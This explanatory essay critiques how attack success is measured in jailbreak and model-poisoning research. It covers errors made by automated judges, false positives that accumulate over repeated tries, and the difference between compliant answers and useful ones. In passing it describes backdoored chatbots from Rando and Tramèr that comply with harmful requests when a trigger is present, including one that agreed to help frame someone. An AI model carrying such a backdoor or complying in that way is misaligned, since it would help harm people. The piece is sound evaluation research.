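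Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that judges 80% of each system's answers correctly. The observed rates are 46% and 60% if the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

Real judges can disagree about which system is safer. The same paper cites results by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%. At least one judge must have been seriously wrong about at least one model.

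Poisoning may make the judge's errors worse, because it can change the style of the answers as well as their content. Rando and Tramèr report that their training process sometimes produced badly formatted or useless text. If a judge misclassifies such text as compliance more often than it misclassifies clear refusals, the poisoned model will seem more harmful than it is. Researchers should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for the clean and the poisoned model, with and without the trigger.

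False positives also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, and each prompt is tried 50 times, an attack will appear to succeed on 39% of prompts even if the model is perfectly safe.

### Does a judged harmful answer do harm?

A judge may apply its criterion perfectly and still count harmless answers as successful attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts that Chu and colleagues had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They concluded that complying with one prompt would clearly break the rules, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several prompts asked whether the model could do something, without giving the details it would need to do it. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over 80% in this category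 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chouldechova and colleagues consider misleading.

The sample answers were often of little use. When asked for persuasive telephone scripts for a political campaign, Llama 3 produced a generic template with blanks for the candidate's name and office. When asked for help with a chatbot for political advocacy, it gave instructions that Chouldechova and colleagues judged "woefully insufficient" for anyone without technical skills. One of Rando and Tramèr's poisoned chatbots agreed to a triggered request for help framing someone for a crime, but its entire answer was "Got it!".

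These are a few hand-picked examples, mostly about political campaigning, so they can't be used to estimate what share of judged successes are useless. But they show that compliance and usefulness need to be measured separately. Suppose attack A gets compliant answers to 80% of requests, but only 5% of those answers would help anyone carry out the request. Attack B gets compliant answers to 20% of requests, and half of those would help. Attack A has four times the success rate, but attack B produces useful answers to 10% of requests, compared with 4% for attack A.

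Even a useful answer adds little harm if the user could have found the same information in a library. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to compare what people can do with and without the poisoned model, and to know how many would try. None of these studies measured either. If the judge and the number of tries are sound, a judged success rate is good evidence that an attacker has weakened a model's refusals, but it doesn't measure how many people would get hurt.
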